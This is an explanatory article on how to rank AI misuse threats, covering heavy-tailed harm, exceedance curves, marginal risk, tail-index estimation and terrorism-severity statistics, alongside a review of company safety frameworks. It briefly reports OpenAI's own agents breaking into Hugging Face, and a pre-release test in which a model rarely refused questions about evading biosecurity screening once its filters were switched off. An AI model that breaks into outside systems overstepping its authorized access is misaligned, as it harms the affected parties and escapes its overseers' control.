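# Ranking AI misuse threats when harms are heavy-tailed and data are sparse

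## The ranking problem and the ideas it needs

AI misuse is deliberate harm that a person commits with help from an AI system. It ranges from making a pathogen or breaking into a power grid to building a pipe bomb or cheating strangers out of their savings. AI companies, outside evaluators and governments cannot test for all of these with equal care, so they rank them, and in 2026 the order came into dispute. The companies' safety frameworks put the rare catastrophic categories first, but some analysts want the companies to take attacks with guns and ordinary explosives as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) ones, because conventional attacks happen far more often.

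In *Overlooking the obvious* (Breaking Defense, September 2026), Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued for change. He reasoned that because terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with conventional weapons, the most likely violent misuse of AI is a better-planned shooting or bombing. A month earlier, Heath (2026) reviewed the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in *Closing the Gap* and found that none treats terrorism as a separate risk area. Heath also acknowledges that some terrorism scholars think the threat is overstated because they see terrorists' use of AI as still ad hoc and experimental.

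The two camps agree that conventional attacks are common, that CBRN attacks are very rare, and that the worst imaginable biological attack is far larger than the worst imaginable shooting. They disagree about how to weigh frequency against size when nobody has good figures for the rare events. Insurers have worked on that question for decades, and most of the vocabulary below comes from them.

### What a rank decides

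Developers choose which dangerous abilities to look for in a new model. Evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute choose what their red teams, the testers who play the attacker, will test. Legislators choose which harms trigger legal duties. The developers' choices carry unusual weight because lawmakers borrowed from them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

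A frontier safety framework is a public document in which a company names the capabilities it considers dangerous and says what it will do once a model has them. OpenAI lists a capability only if its harm would be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. A truck bomb built with a chatbot's advice is plausible, and its damage is irreversible. It would have trouble meeting the novelty test, since people built truck bombs long before chatbots. It would probably fail the severity test too, because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

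OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), to meet its legal obligations in California and the EU. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 in April 2026. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the AI Act, has its own list of "systemic risks".

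| Framework | Misuse by people | AI conduct and AI research |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | CBRN; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Loss of control |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, with separate thresholds for known and novel ones | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development |
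| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Machine-learning research; misalignment |
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | CBRN; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Loss of control |

The first row may become outdated, since OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. Cyber is the exception among the misuse categories. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which compares the three companies' wording, points out that Anthropic dropped its cyber category in version 3.0 of its policy. Anthropic still evaluates cyber capability, but the policy does not commit it to adding safeguards, whatever the results.

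Fraud and conventional explosives have no separate category in any row. (Heath's summary of the EU Code adds high-yield explosives to the CBRN group; OpenAI's document for complying with the Code does not.) Size alone does not explain the omission. OpenAI's legal framework counts a single incident as severe if a model materially contributes to it and it kills more than 50 people or costs more than $1 billion, and the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing killed 168. Within the CBRN group, OpenAI says it puts biological evaluations first because biological threats have higher potential severity. This ranks threats by their worst case, and the stated reason does not include frequency.

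A place on the list brings resources. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, controls on who may bypass them, red-teaming, payments to outsiders who find weaknesses, and security around the model. When a Google DeepMind model reaches the critical level for CBRN, staff must write a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable), and an internal body must accept it before outside release. In the Breaking Defense article, Brobst adds less formal benefits of CBRN's position: a year of specialist hiring, regular attention in the companies' risk reports, and grants to outside organisations.

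OpenAI's experience with its Astra model gives an idea of the burden that safeguards can impose. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" cyber level. OpenAI applies that level to a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. OpenAI then extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools and held Astra workloads to its strictest security rules, so many were paused until engineers could move them. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing it covers. The company also stopped some training for two weeks, partly in response to the July break-in by its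 own agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra with stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model and more monitoring.

A model that became much better at helping someone plan a shooting would not cross any threshold in these frameworks or trigger any of those steps. The three companies still prohibit terrorist use in their terms, and Heath finds extremism among the red-teaming scenarios or content tests that Anthropic and OpenAI describe for recent models. But there has been little public testing. Heath counts two published exercises devoted to terrorism before July 2026, a West Point study of 2,250 requests across five platforms and a benchmark called XGuard with 3,840 prompts. Both were academic, neither was repeated, and both found that safeguards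 failed at meaningful rates.

### What a heavy tail is

If Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, joined a thousand adults of average height, the group's average height would rise by about a millimetre. If someone worth $200 billion joined instead, the group's average wealth would rise by about $200 million.

A quantity is heavy-tailed when its largest values are so large, relative to how often they occur, that they make up much of the total. Height is thin-tailed, because its extreme values are rare and also not very extreme. Wealth and deaths in war are heavy-tailed. Most wars kill thousands or tens of thousands of people, but the Second World War killed perhaps 70 million. The average death toll of wars between 1815 and 1913 would have been a poor guide to the death toll of the next thirty years.

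Deaths from terrorism follow the same pattern on a smaller scale. Many attacks kill nobody, a few kill dozens, and those of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people. The possible range is much wider for biological weapons. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, while Anthropic sets its threshold for novel weapons at events as bad as COVID-19 or worse, with millions of deaths. How heavy the tail is in any one category has to be judged from evidence, and it matters because in the most extreme cases the average never stabilizes, however much data accumulates.

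### Frequency, severity and the exceedance curve

Frequency is the number of harmful events in a year, and severity is the harm each one does. Multiplying frequency by average severity gives the year's total harm. For example, the FBI's internet crime centre received 859,532 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, figures that Anterola and colleagues use in their cyber model. The average reported loss was about $19,300 per complaint.

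For future years nobody knows the total, so analysts work with expected annual harm, the probability-weighted average harm per year. Insurers call the same thing average annual loss. Anterola and colleagues write it for each route to an attack as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the expected harm from a success. The first two together give the frequency of successful attacks. An AI system could raise any of the three: more people might try, more of them might succeed, or each success might do more damage.

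Two invented categories show what this average does and doesn't capture. In the first, attackers succeed 20 times every year and kill five people each time, for a total of 100 deaths a year. In the second, there is a 1% chance each year of a single attack that kills 10,000 people, and there are no other attacks. Its expected annual harm is 1% of 10,000, also 100 deaths. The two categories therefore rank equally on expected annual harm, although the first kills people every year and the second will probably kill no one during a given official's career.

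An exceedance curve shows the difference. For each size of loss, it gives the chance of a loss at least that large in a year. (Insurers draw one curve for the year's total loss and another for its largest single event; this example uses the total.) In the frequent category, the chance of at least 100 deaths in a year is 100%, and the chance of 101 or more is zero. In the rare category, the chance is 1% for at least 100 deaths, at least 1,000 and at least 10,000. The area under each curve is the expected annual harm, which is 100 deaths in both cases.

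The return period of a loss is one divided by its yearly chance. A loss with a 1% chance each year has a return period of 100 years, and people call it a 1-in-100-year loss. The phrase misleads many readers because it suggests that such losses occur at regular intervals. If the chance stays at 1% and the years are independent, there is a 63% chance of at least one such loss in a century and a 37% chance of none. Two can also occur in consecutive years.

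### Why the record does not settle the order

Suppose the 1% in the example was a guess, and the true figure could be half or double that. At 0.5%, the rare category causes 50 expected deaths a year and ranks below the frequent one, but at 2% it causes 200 and ranks well above it. The order depends entirely on one small probability, as it usually does when a few large events cause most of the harm, so better data on the frequent attacks would hardly help.

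The record of rare attacks is also too short to supply that probability. Twenty years without an attack is the most likely outcome whether the yearly probability is 0.5%, 1% or 2%, with chances of 90%, 82% and 67% respectively. Chatbots have been in wide use for about four years, and the chances of four years without an attack are 98%, 96% and 92%. The absence of an AI-assisted mass-casualty attack so far therefore barely helps to distinguish between the three probabilities. Evaluators face much the same problem with real CBRN terrorism. There have been a handful of chemical and biological attacks in recent decades, and Brobst notes in Breaking Defense that no radiological or nuclear attack has ever taken place.

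Short records matter in practice because some frameworks take past incidents into account. Google DeepMind includes the "historical incidence and severity of related events" among the things its staff may consider when they judge safeguards, and it allows weaker safeguards where the data suggest that attempts are unlikely. That is sensible for a frequent crime, but a clean record is very weak evidence about a category with a 1-in-100-year loss. Anterola and colleagues ran into the same lack of data when they tried to derive numerical thresholds from expected harm. They managed a provisional version for cyber but concluded that the public evidence on biological risk was too thin to support a number. Biology is also the field that OpenAI tests first within its CBRN group.

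Evaluators therefore look at what they can count, such as arrests, disrupted plots, banned accounts and reported incidents. These counts depend on how much misuse is detected or reported, as well as how much occurs. A company that doubles its investigations team may ban twice as many accounts even if misuse has not changed. Reported losses have a similar weakness. Anterola and colleagues compare the FBI's $16.6 billion with an estimate of about $500 billion a year for cybercrime worldwide, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The gap is thirtyfold partly because the larger figure covers the whole world and includes spending on defence. Even so, they treat the FBI figure as a lower bound and warn that a threshold based on it would be far too low. The share that goes unreported probably also differs between fraud, hacking and terrorist plots, which is worse for a ranking than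 a uniform undercount because it can change the order.

### Why insurers turned to catastrophe models

Property insurers once had a similar problem with hurricanes. For most of the twentieth century they set prices largely from their own past claims. Hurricane Hugo cost them about $4 billion in 1989, more than any hurricane before it. Three years later Hurricane Andrew hit Florida and cost them about $15 billion, and around a dozen insurers failed. Insurers had little warning of this in their records, because severe storms rarely strike any one stretch of coast and the old claims came from a time when southern Florida had far fewer houses.

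A few specialist firms had started building an alternative in the late 1980s, and after Andrew most of the industry adopted it. A catastrophe model combines a catalogue of possible events with what is exposed to them and how badly each event would damage it, to give an exceedance curve. For hurricanes, the modeller generates thousands of possible storms and works out the damage each would do to today's insured buildings from the wind speed at each address. Repeating this for 10,000 simulated years and sorting the years by loss gives the curve, on which the hundredth-worst year marks the 1-in-100-year loss. An insurer can then estimate the loss from a disaster that has never happened, using components that engineers and meteorologists can check separately. An evaluator of AI misuse wants a similar estimate, but would have to build the catalogue from judgements about what people will attempt,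 and attackers, unlike storms, adapt when defences improve.

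## Deciding what to rank: categories, units of harm and the part AI adds

Before ranking threats, an evaluator has to decide what belongs in categories such as "biological", whether to count deaths or dollars, and whether to count all the harm in a category or only the harm AI adds. Each decision can change which category ranks first, so two evaluators with identical data can produce different rankings.

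### How wide a category is

The way an evaluator groups threats can change their ranking even when the danger stays the same. In an invented example, biological attacks cause 60 expected deaths a year, shootings 50, bombings 45 and chemical attacks 30, so biology ranks first. If the evaluator merges shootings and bombings into "conventional attacks", that category ranks first with 95. If the evaluator instead splits biology into known pathogens (35) and novel ones (25), shootings rank first and neither half of biology is in the top two.

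Real categories differ in width at least this much. Anterola and colleagues list five biological scenarios, from a novice who follows a published protocol for a known agent to a state programme with a new agent. They compare nine cyber scenarios, from phishing by low-skilled criminals to state operations. Ranking "cyber" against "biological" therefore compares the sum of nine scenarios with the sum of five, and anyone could divide either list further.

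*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to keep units similar in breadth. It divides each field of risk by actor, target and vector (the means of attack), then models the combinations that matter most. A workable ranking rule based on this is to give each unit one tier of actor, one kind of target and one means of attack, and to merge two units only if the same test and the same safeguard would cover both. The condition for merging follows from the purpose of ranking, which is to decide which threats get testing and safeguards first. Phishing by email and phishing by text message can therefore share a unit, but novices working with known pathogens and experts designing new ones should be in separate units because they need different kinds of help from a model.

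The rule leaves room for judgement, since "known pathogens" could be one unit or twenty. The evaluator should therefore publish the merges and rerun the ranking with the largest ones undone. But splitting units leaves fewer past events to base each estimate on.

A broad category can also hide the fact that only some of its threats are tested. OpenAI treats CBRN as one category in its legal framework but builds safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats, so ranking "CBRN" first would do little about radiological ones. OpenAI also writes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

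Legislators also draw category lines. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of California's law on frontier AI, under which even a very large harm counts as catastrophic only if it involves one of three kinds of model conduct. The model must give expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A truck bombing that a person planned with a chatbot's help would seem to fall outside all three, as would a ransomware attack in which the criminals closely supervised the model.

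### Deaths and dollars

Fraud mostly causes financial losses, while pathogens mostly cause deaths. Murray and colleagues choose the unit of harm based on the field of risk, and use dollars for cyber. Anterola and colleagues use dollars for cyber and casualties for biology. Using different units works while each field has its own model, but a single ranking needs either one unit or a way to convert between units.

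Analysts usually convert deaths into dollars using the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay $140 to cut their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $14 million to prevent one death on average, so the value is $14 million. The US Department of Transportation's recent figures are close to that.

Whether a form of extortion that costs $3 billion a year and kills nobody would rank above a form of poisoning that kills 200 people a year and destroys no property depends on the dollar value assigned to a death. At $14 million per death, the poisonings count as $2.8 billion and rank second, but at $20 million they count as $4 billion and rank first. The two change places at $15 million, well within the range of values that a reasonable person might choose.

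Legal and company thresholds imply exchange rates of their own, because most of them set a number of people beside a sum of money.

| Threshold | People | Money | Dollars per person | Single incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of property damage or loss | $20 million | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | The same | The same | $20 million | Yes |
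| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | More than 50 killed | $1 billion of property damage or loss | $20 million | Yes |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | Very roughly $100 million | Not stated |

The legislators probably did not intend the ratio as a price on life. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier SB 53 draft gives the threshold as more than 100 people or more than $1 billion, which implies $10 million per person. The legislature later halved the number of people, which doubled the implied rate to $20 million. The poisonings above would rank second at the earlier rate and first at the enacted one. The two state laws count a serious injury the same as a death, while OpenAI's legal framework mentions only deaths.

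Converting deaths to dollars becomes harder to justify as the death toll grows. At $14 million each, ten million deaths come to $140 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year, so nobody could pay that much to prevent them. The $14 million figure is based on what people pay to avoid small risks to themselves, and applying it to a pandemic is a moral choice that the original data cannot support. The figure also includes part of a victim's lost earnings, so adding future wages to the economic damage counts that part twice. Evaluators should use the same value for everyone, because people with less money pay less for safety, and local values would therefore rank attacks on poor countries lower.

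Anterola and colleagues measure biological harm in casualties, partly to avoid "adding a contestable conversion parameter". For a ranking across fields, it is better to report deaths and dollars in separate columns and publish the dollar value per death at which each pair of categories would swap ranks. Readers can then apply their own value.

### One incident or a whole year

New York has recently amended the RAISE Act, so older summaries of it are out of date. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes the earlier test of "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended law replaces this test with California's definition of catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)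 quotes the new text, which includes the words "arising from a single incident". The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

OpenAI's higher threshold may change as well. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that most of the Preparedness Framework dates from December 2023, and that OpenAI thinks the framework no longer fits the systems the company is building. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) still covers the framework's three existing fields.

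The state thresholds apply to a "single incident", so they are a poor yardstick for expected annual harm. Half a million thefts of $20,000 each add up to $10 billion a year, ten times the $1 billion threshold, but no single theft comes near it. A power grid attack that would cost $50 billion and has a 1-in-200 chance each year far exceeds the threshold if it happens, but its expected annual harm is only $250 million. Someone who compared yearly averages with the threshold would therefore flag the thefts and miss the grid attack, even though the definition covers only the attack.

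Anterola and colleagues still compare yearly cyber harm with the $1 billion threshold, though they say that they use it only as a rough reference and that most of their yearly total comes from many small events. The threshold should be compared with the exceedance curve for the largest single event, which gives the probability that at least one incident this year passes $1 billion. That probability is practically zero for the thefts and 0.5% for the grid attack. Neither law sets a limit for it. The definition requires only a "foreseeable and material risk", so the evaluator has to choose the limit.

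SB 53 also leaves "single incident" undefined. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and caused damage that the US government put at about $10 billion. That easily passes the threshold if NotPetya counts as one incident, but if each company's loss is counted separately, almost every loss falls below it, although the drug maker Merck put its own at about $1.4 billion. A sensible convention for ranking is to treat all the harm from one attack or malware release as a single incident, even if the victims are far apart.

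### What AI adds

The fifty deaths in the statutes are deaths to which a model "materially" contributes. An AI developer can do little about the rest, so the ranking should usually be of marginal risk, the expected harm that AI adds. Anterola and colleagues calculate N × P × h (attempts, chance of success and harm per success) for each pathway, once with AI and once without, and add up the differences:

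ΔE[H] = Σ (N × P × h with AI − N × P × h without AI)

Here Σ is the sum over every pathway in the category. Murray and colleagues split N further, into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes in a year. The split is useful because AI might draw in new attackers without leading existing ones to make more attempts.

In the following example every number is invented, and the harm is in deaths a year.

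| Pathway | Without AI | With AI | AI adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shootings | 100 × 60% × 10 = 600 | 100 × 61% × 10 = 610 | 10 |
| Bombings | 100 × 40% × 10 = 400 | 100 × 44% × 10 = 440 | 40 |
| Biological attack, known pathogen | 2 × 0.1% × 50,000 = 100 | 3 × 0.2% × 50,000 = 300 | 200 |

With AI available, conventional attacks kill 1,050 people a year and biological attacks kill 300. AI adds only 50 of the conventional deaths but 200 of the biological ones, so it adds more to the smaller category. Brobst bases much of his argument in Breaking Defense on the frequency of conventional attacks, which is mainly evidence about total harm. To rank conventional attacks higher by marginal risk, he would also need evidence that AI makes attackers noticeably more numerous, successful or deadly.

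The biological figure is sensitive to its assumptions, however. If AI brought in no new attackers and raised existing attackers' chance of success only from 0.1% to 0.12%, it would add 20 deaths, and conventional attacks would rank first. Nobody has measured such a success rate nearly that precisely.

The result also depends on what "without AI" means. OpenAI's threshold for help to novices with biological and chemical weapons compares a model with the tools available in 2021. If a company instead compared each new model with those already on the market, the added risk would look small every time, but five releases in a row that each raised the harm by 10% would together raise it by 61%. SB 53 partly prevents this. It excludes information that is publicly accessible in a similar form, but only from "a source other than a foundation model", so a developer cannot excuse a dangerous answer by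 pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives it too.

Attackers can also switch methods. If a model persuades a would-be bomber to try poison, the chemical category gains an attempt and the bombing category loses one. An evaluator who looks only at the chemical category will overstate what AI adds overall. AI also helps defenders, for example by finding software flaws before criminals do. Anterola and colleagues leave this help out of their cyber estimate and call the result gross harm. A ranking that subtracts this help in one category has to subtract it in all of them.

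### Who has access, and for how long

How much harm a model adds depends on who can use it. Anterola and colleagues handle this with a multiplier. Public access through the developer's servers counts as 1, vetted access as less than 1, and open weights can count as more than 1, because anyone who downloads the model can copy it, retrain it and remove its safeguards. If vetting cut the biological risk in the example to a fifth, AI would add 40 deaths there, fewer than the 50 it adds through conventional attacks under public access, so the order would reverse again. The paper's multipliers are assumptions, though, and the true ones probably differ by attacker, since an identity check may stop a novice but barely slow a foreign intelligence service.

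The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, shows how much a model's configuration matters. SecureBio tested several versions of the OpenAI model that differed only in their safeguards. With the separate biological filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them, and the versions with full production safeguards refused throughout. A claim that "GPT-6.2 Astra is dangerous in biology" should therefore specify the version. Refusals in a test also do not establish the multiplier, since determined users may get around them.

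The choice of period can change the ranking, because the harm that AI adds may grow faster in some categories than in others. Suppose AI adds a steady 50 deaths a year in one category, and in another adds 10 in the first year and doubles that number annually. The steady category ranks higher over one year, but over five years it adds 250 deaths and the growing one adds 310. A longer period requires more guesswork about future models and defences. One year is a natural choice for a model on the developer's own servers, since SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least annually and they can tighten access in the meantime. Open weights call for a longer period, because the developer cannot withdraw them once they are released.

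### A specification to fill in

An evaluator can record these choices on one page per category before collecting any estimates. The example entries are for biological attacks by novices.

| Item | What to write | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | What the ranking will decide | Which tests to fund in 2027 |
| Category | Actor, means and target, with exclusions | Novices with basic science training; known pathogens; civilians. Excludes toxins and novel pathogens |
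| Merges | Narrower units combined, and why | All known pathogens, because one set of tests covers them |
| Harm | What counts, in which unit | Deaths; economic damage in a separate column |
| Exchange rate | Dollars per death, and the value at which the category changes places with its neighbours | $14 million; changes places with fraud at $__ million |
| Incident | What counts as one event | All harm from one release by one group |
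| Measures | Yearly total and single-event figure | Expected deaths a year; yearly chance of an incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
| Baseline | The world without which AI | Tools available in 2021 |
| Pathways | Attempts, chance of success and harm per success, with and without AI; low, central and high values | One line for each way of obtaining the pathogen |
| Offsets | Help to defenders; attackers who switch methods | Both included, here and in every other category |
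| Release condition | Who has access, and which safeguards are on | Public access, full production safeguards |
| Period | Start and length | One year from January 2027 |

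## Estimating severity from a short record

The specification above includes the expected harm from a successful attack. For a frequent crime, an evaluator can average past losses. For a heavy-tailed category, that average is usually too low because most short records lack the largest events. To correct for this, statisticians fit a curve to the moderately large events and extend it to sizes not yet observed. This fixes the worst errors of averaging, but the estimate depends heavily on how steeply the curve falls, which is very uncertain with only a few dozen events.

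### The Pareto tail

The usual curve is the Pareto tail, also known as a power law. Above some threshold m, the chance that an event is larger than x is

P(X > x) = (m / x)^a

The exponent a is the tail index, and a lower index means a heavier tail. Events ten times as large are a hundred times as rare when the index is 2, but only ten times as rare when it is 1.

The tail index also determines whether the events have an average size. For an index above 1, the mean is

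mean = a × m / (a − 1)

As the index falls towards 1, the denominator approaches zero and the mean grows without limit. At 1 or below the mean is infinite, and at 2 or below the variance is infinite. No attack can kill infinitely many people, so in practice an infinite mean describes the extreme case from section one, in which the average never stabilizes because every so often a new event is large enough to pull it up again. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) gives a simple way to produce such numbers, which is to divide 1 by a random number between 0 and 1. Half the results are below 2, but the chance of a result above x is 1/x, so the tail index is exactly 1 and the mean is infinite.

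An evaluator also needs to know how much of the expected harm comes from very large events. Events above size x have a mean of a × x / (a − 1), and they make up a fraction (m / x)^a of all events. Multiplying these two figures and dividing by the overall mean gives

share of expected harm above x = (m / x)^(a − 1)

When the tail index is close to 1, the share of expected harm from events larger than x falls very slowly as x grows, so events far larger than any in the record can account for most of the expected harm.

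Published figures need careful reading because papers describe the same tail with different parameters. Some report the exponent of the density (the curve whose area gives the probabilities), which is the tail index plus one. Others fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a slightly more flexible curve with the same kind of tail, and report its shape parameter ξ, which is one divided by the tail index. A tail index of 0.8 can therefore appear as 0.8, 1.8 or 1.25.

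### A ten-year record that reverses the order

Suppose category A kills 100 people every year in many small attacks. Category B has two attacks a year, each of which kills at least 10 people, with a tail index of 1.1. B averages 1.1 × 10 / 0.1 = 110 deaths an attack, or 220 a year, so it is more than twice as harmful as A. The next table divides B's attacks by size.

| Deaths in the attack | Share of attacks | Average time between them | Share of expected deaths |
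|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 99 | 92% | 6.5 months | 21% |
| 100 to 999 | 7.3% | 7 years | 16% |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 0.6% | 86 years | 13% |
| 10,000 or more | 0.05% | 1,000 years | 50% |

Attacks that kill 1,000 or more people account for 63% of B's expected harm, but only 1 attack in 158 is that large. A ten-year record contains 20 attacks, and there is an 88% chance that none of them is that large. In a record with no such attack, the average attack kills about 41 people, which comes to 82 deaths a year. An evaluator who compared this with A's 100 deaths a year would conclude that B was the safer category.

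Waiting for more data helps little. A fifty-year record has a 53% chance of containing no attack that kills at least 1,000 people. If one occurs within the ten years, it will probably kill about 1,900 people and raise the yearly average for B from about 82 to about 265. That single event would move B from below A to far above it, although the danger had not changed.

### How much twenty events can tell

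Fitting a tail avoids some of this because the moderately large attacks also contain information about the slope. The standard method is the Hill estimator. The evaluator divides the size of each event above the threshold by the threshold, takes the natural logarithms of the ratios, averages them, and divides 1 by the average. Four attacks that killed 12, 15, 25 and 90 people, with a threshold of 10, give a tail index of 1.08. If the largest had killed 900 instead, the estimate would be 0.67 and the fitted mean would be infinite.

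The standard error of the estimated tail index is roughly the index divided by the square root of the number of events. For category B's 20 attacks it is 1.1 / √20, or about 0.25, so the range within one standard error is 0.85 to 1.35. At 1.35 the expected harm is 77 deaths a year, and at 0.85 it is infinite. The ranking of A and B reverses at an index of 1.25, which is inside that range. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 480 attacks, or 240 years of data.

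A fitted tail would therefore stop the evaluator from confidently ranking B below A, but it would not establish that B ranks higher. Reporting the index at which two categories change places is still useful, as section two recommended for the dollar value of a death. A reader who knows that the order depends on whether the index is above or below 1.25 can at least look for evidence on that point.

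### An attack on the scale of 9/11

Terrorism is one of the few kinds of violent misuse with enough recorded events to seriously attempt an estimate of severity. In *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) estimated how probable an attack as deadly as 9/11 had been, given the other attacks on record. They used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007. To keep 9/11 from influencing its own estimated probability, they removed the New York attack, which the database lists with 2,749 deaths. The deadliest remaining event was a coordinated truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, in August 2007, which killed about 500 people, so they had to extrapolate to more than five times the largest death toll in their data.

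Clauset and Woodard first chose the threshold above which to fit a power law. If the threshold is too low, the fit includes small attacks that do not follow a power law, and if it is too high, the fit discards useful data. They tried many values and kept the one that minimized the largest gap between the fitted curve and the data. This gave a threshold of 10 deaths and left 994 attacks. The density exponent was 2.4, so the tail index was 1.4, which implies a mean of about 35 deaths for attacks above the threshold and an infinite variance.

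In a simple version of their calculation, the chance that an attack with at least 10 deaths kills at least 2,749 people is (10 / 2,749)^1.4, or about 1 in 2,600. With 994 such attacks, the expected number on the scale of 9/11 is 0.38, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.38), or 32%.

That calculation treats the fitted index as exact. To account for its error, Clauset and Woodard used a bootstrap. They drew attacks at random from the real list to make a new list of the same length, in which some attacks appeared several times and others not at all. They then refitted the tail and recalculated the probability, repeating the whole process 10,000 times. With the threshold fixed at 10, the average probability was 30%. When they chose a new threshold for every list, the average rose to 35% and the interval became much wider, because thresholds of 4 or 5 fitted best in 15% of the lists and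 gave heavier tails.

Finally, they replaced the power law with two curves that eventually fall faster, the log-normal and the stretched exponential. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve. A stretched exponential falls more slowly than an ordinary exponential.

| Tail model | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, new threshold each time | 35% | 18–67% |
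| Power law, threshold of 10 | 30% | 20–41% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

Statistical tests could not show which of these curves fitted best. An earlier paper, *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007), had rejected the log-normal, so even the set of plausible curves differed between two analyses of much the same record.

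The range of 11 to 35% was precise enough to answer Clauset and Woodard's question of whether 9/11 was a statistical anomaly. They would have called it one at a probability below about 1%, and every model's estimate was well above that. A ranking needs more precision, because a threefold difference in the estimated probability of the largest events can easily reverse the order. The difference also grows with event size, because the log-normal falls ever more steeply.

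### How the categories change the answer

The same data give quite different results when Clauset and Woodard divide them. International attacks, in which attacker and target come from different countries, make up 12% of the database. Their density exponent is 1.93, so the tail index is 0.93 and the fitted mean is infinite. The estimated chance of an attack on the scale of 9/11 is 48% from these attacks alone, higher than from the full dataset. An evaluator who ranked "terrorism" would have a finite mean to work with, while one who ranked "international terrorism" would not. (That fit uses every attack with at least one death, so small attacks have a strong influence on it, and the slope among very large attacks could be different.)

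Splitting the attacks by weapon has a similar effect, raising the overall probability to 56%, compared with 30% for all attacks together at the fixed threshold and 35% with a variable one. This is probably partly because each weapon has fewer attacks, which makes its index less certain. Underestimating the index raises the estimated probability of a huge event more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it, so uncertainty raises the average estimate.

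Explosives had the highest chance of producing such an attack over the forty years, at 37%, followed by fire at 14% and firearms at 12%. The chance for chemical and biological weapons was 2.3%, with an interval from zero to 8.5%. Clauset and Woodard explain that chemical and biological attacks have a heavy tail but were rare enough at every size that such a large one was still unlikely. Their estimates support Brobst's case for taking conventional attacks seriously, at least for events of a few thousand deaths and in a world without AI. They are much less informative about a pandemic, which would be about a thousand times larger and spread by itself.

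The estimate also depends on the database. With the Global Terrorism Database, which defines terrorism more broadly, the probability was 53%, with an interval from 12% to 85%. The second-largest event in that database was a massacre of 1,180 Tutsi refugees in Rwanda in 1994, which the other database omits.

### The forecasts for 2012 to 2021

Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of at least one attack with 2,749 deaths or more from 2012 to 2021. They assumed the severity of attacks would follow the same distribution as before, and tried three values for the number of deadly attacks a year.

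| Deadly attacks a year | Log-normal | Stretched exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 400, the level of 1998–2002 | 4% | 7% | 12% |
| About 2,000, the level of 2007 | 19% | 31% | 46% |
| About 10,000 | 64% | 82% | 94% |

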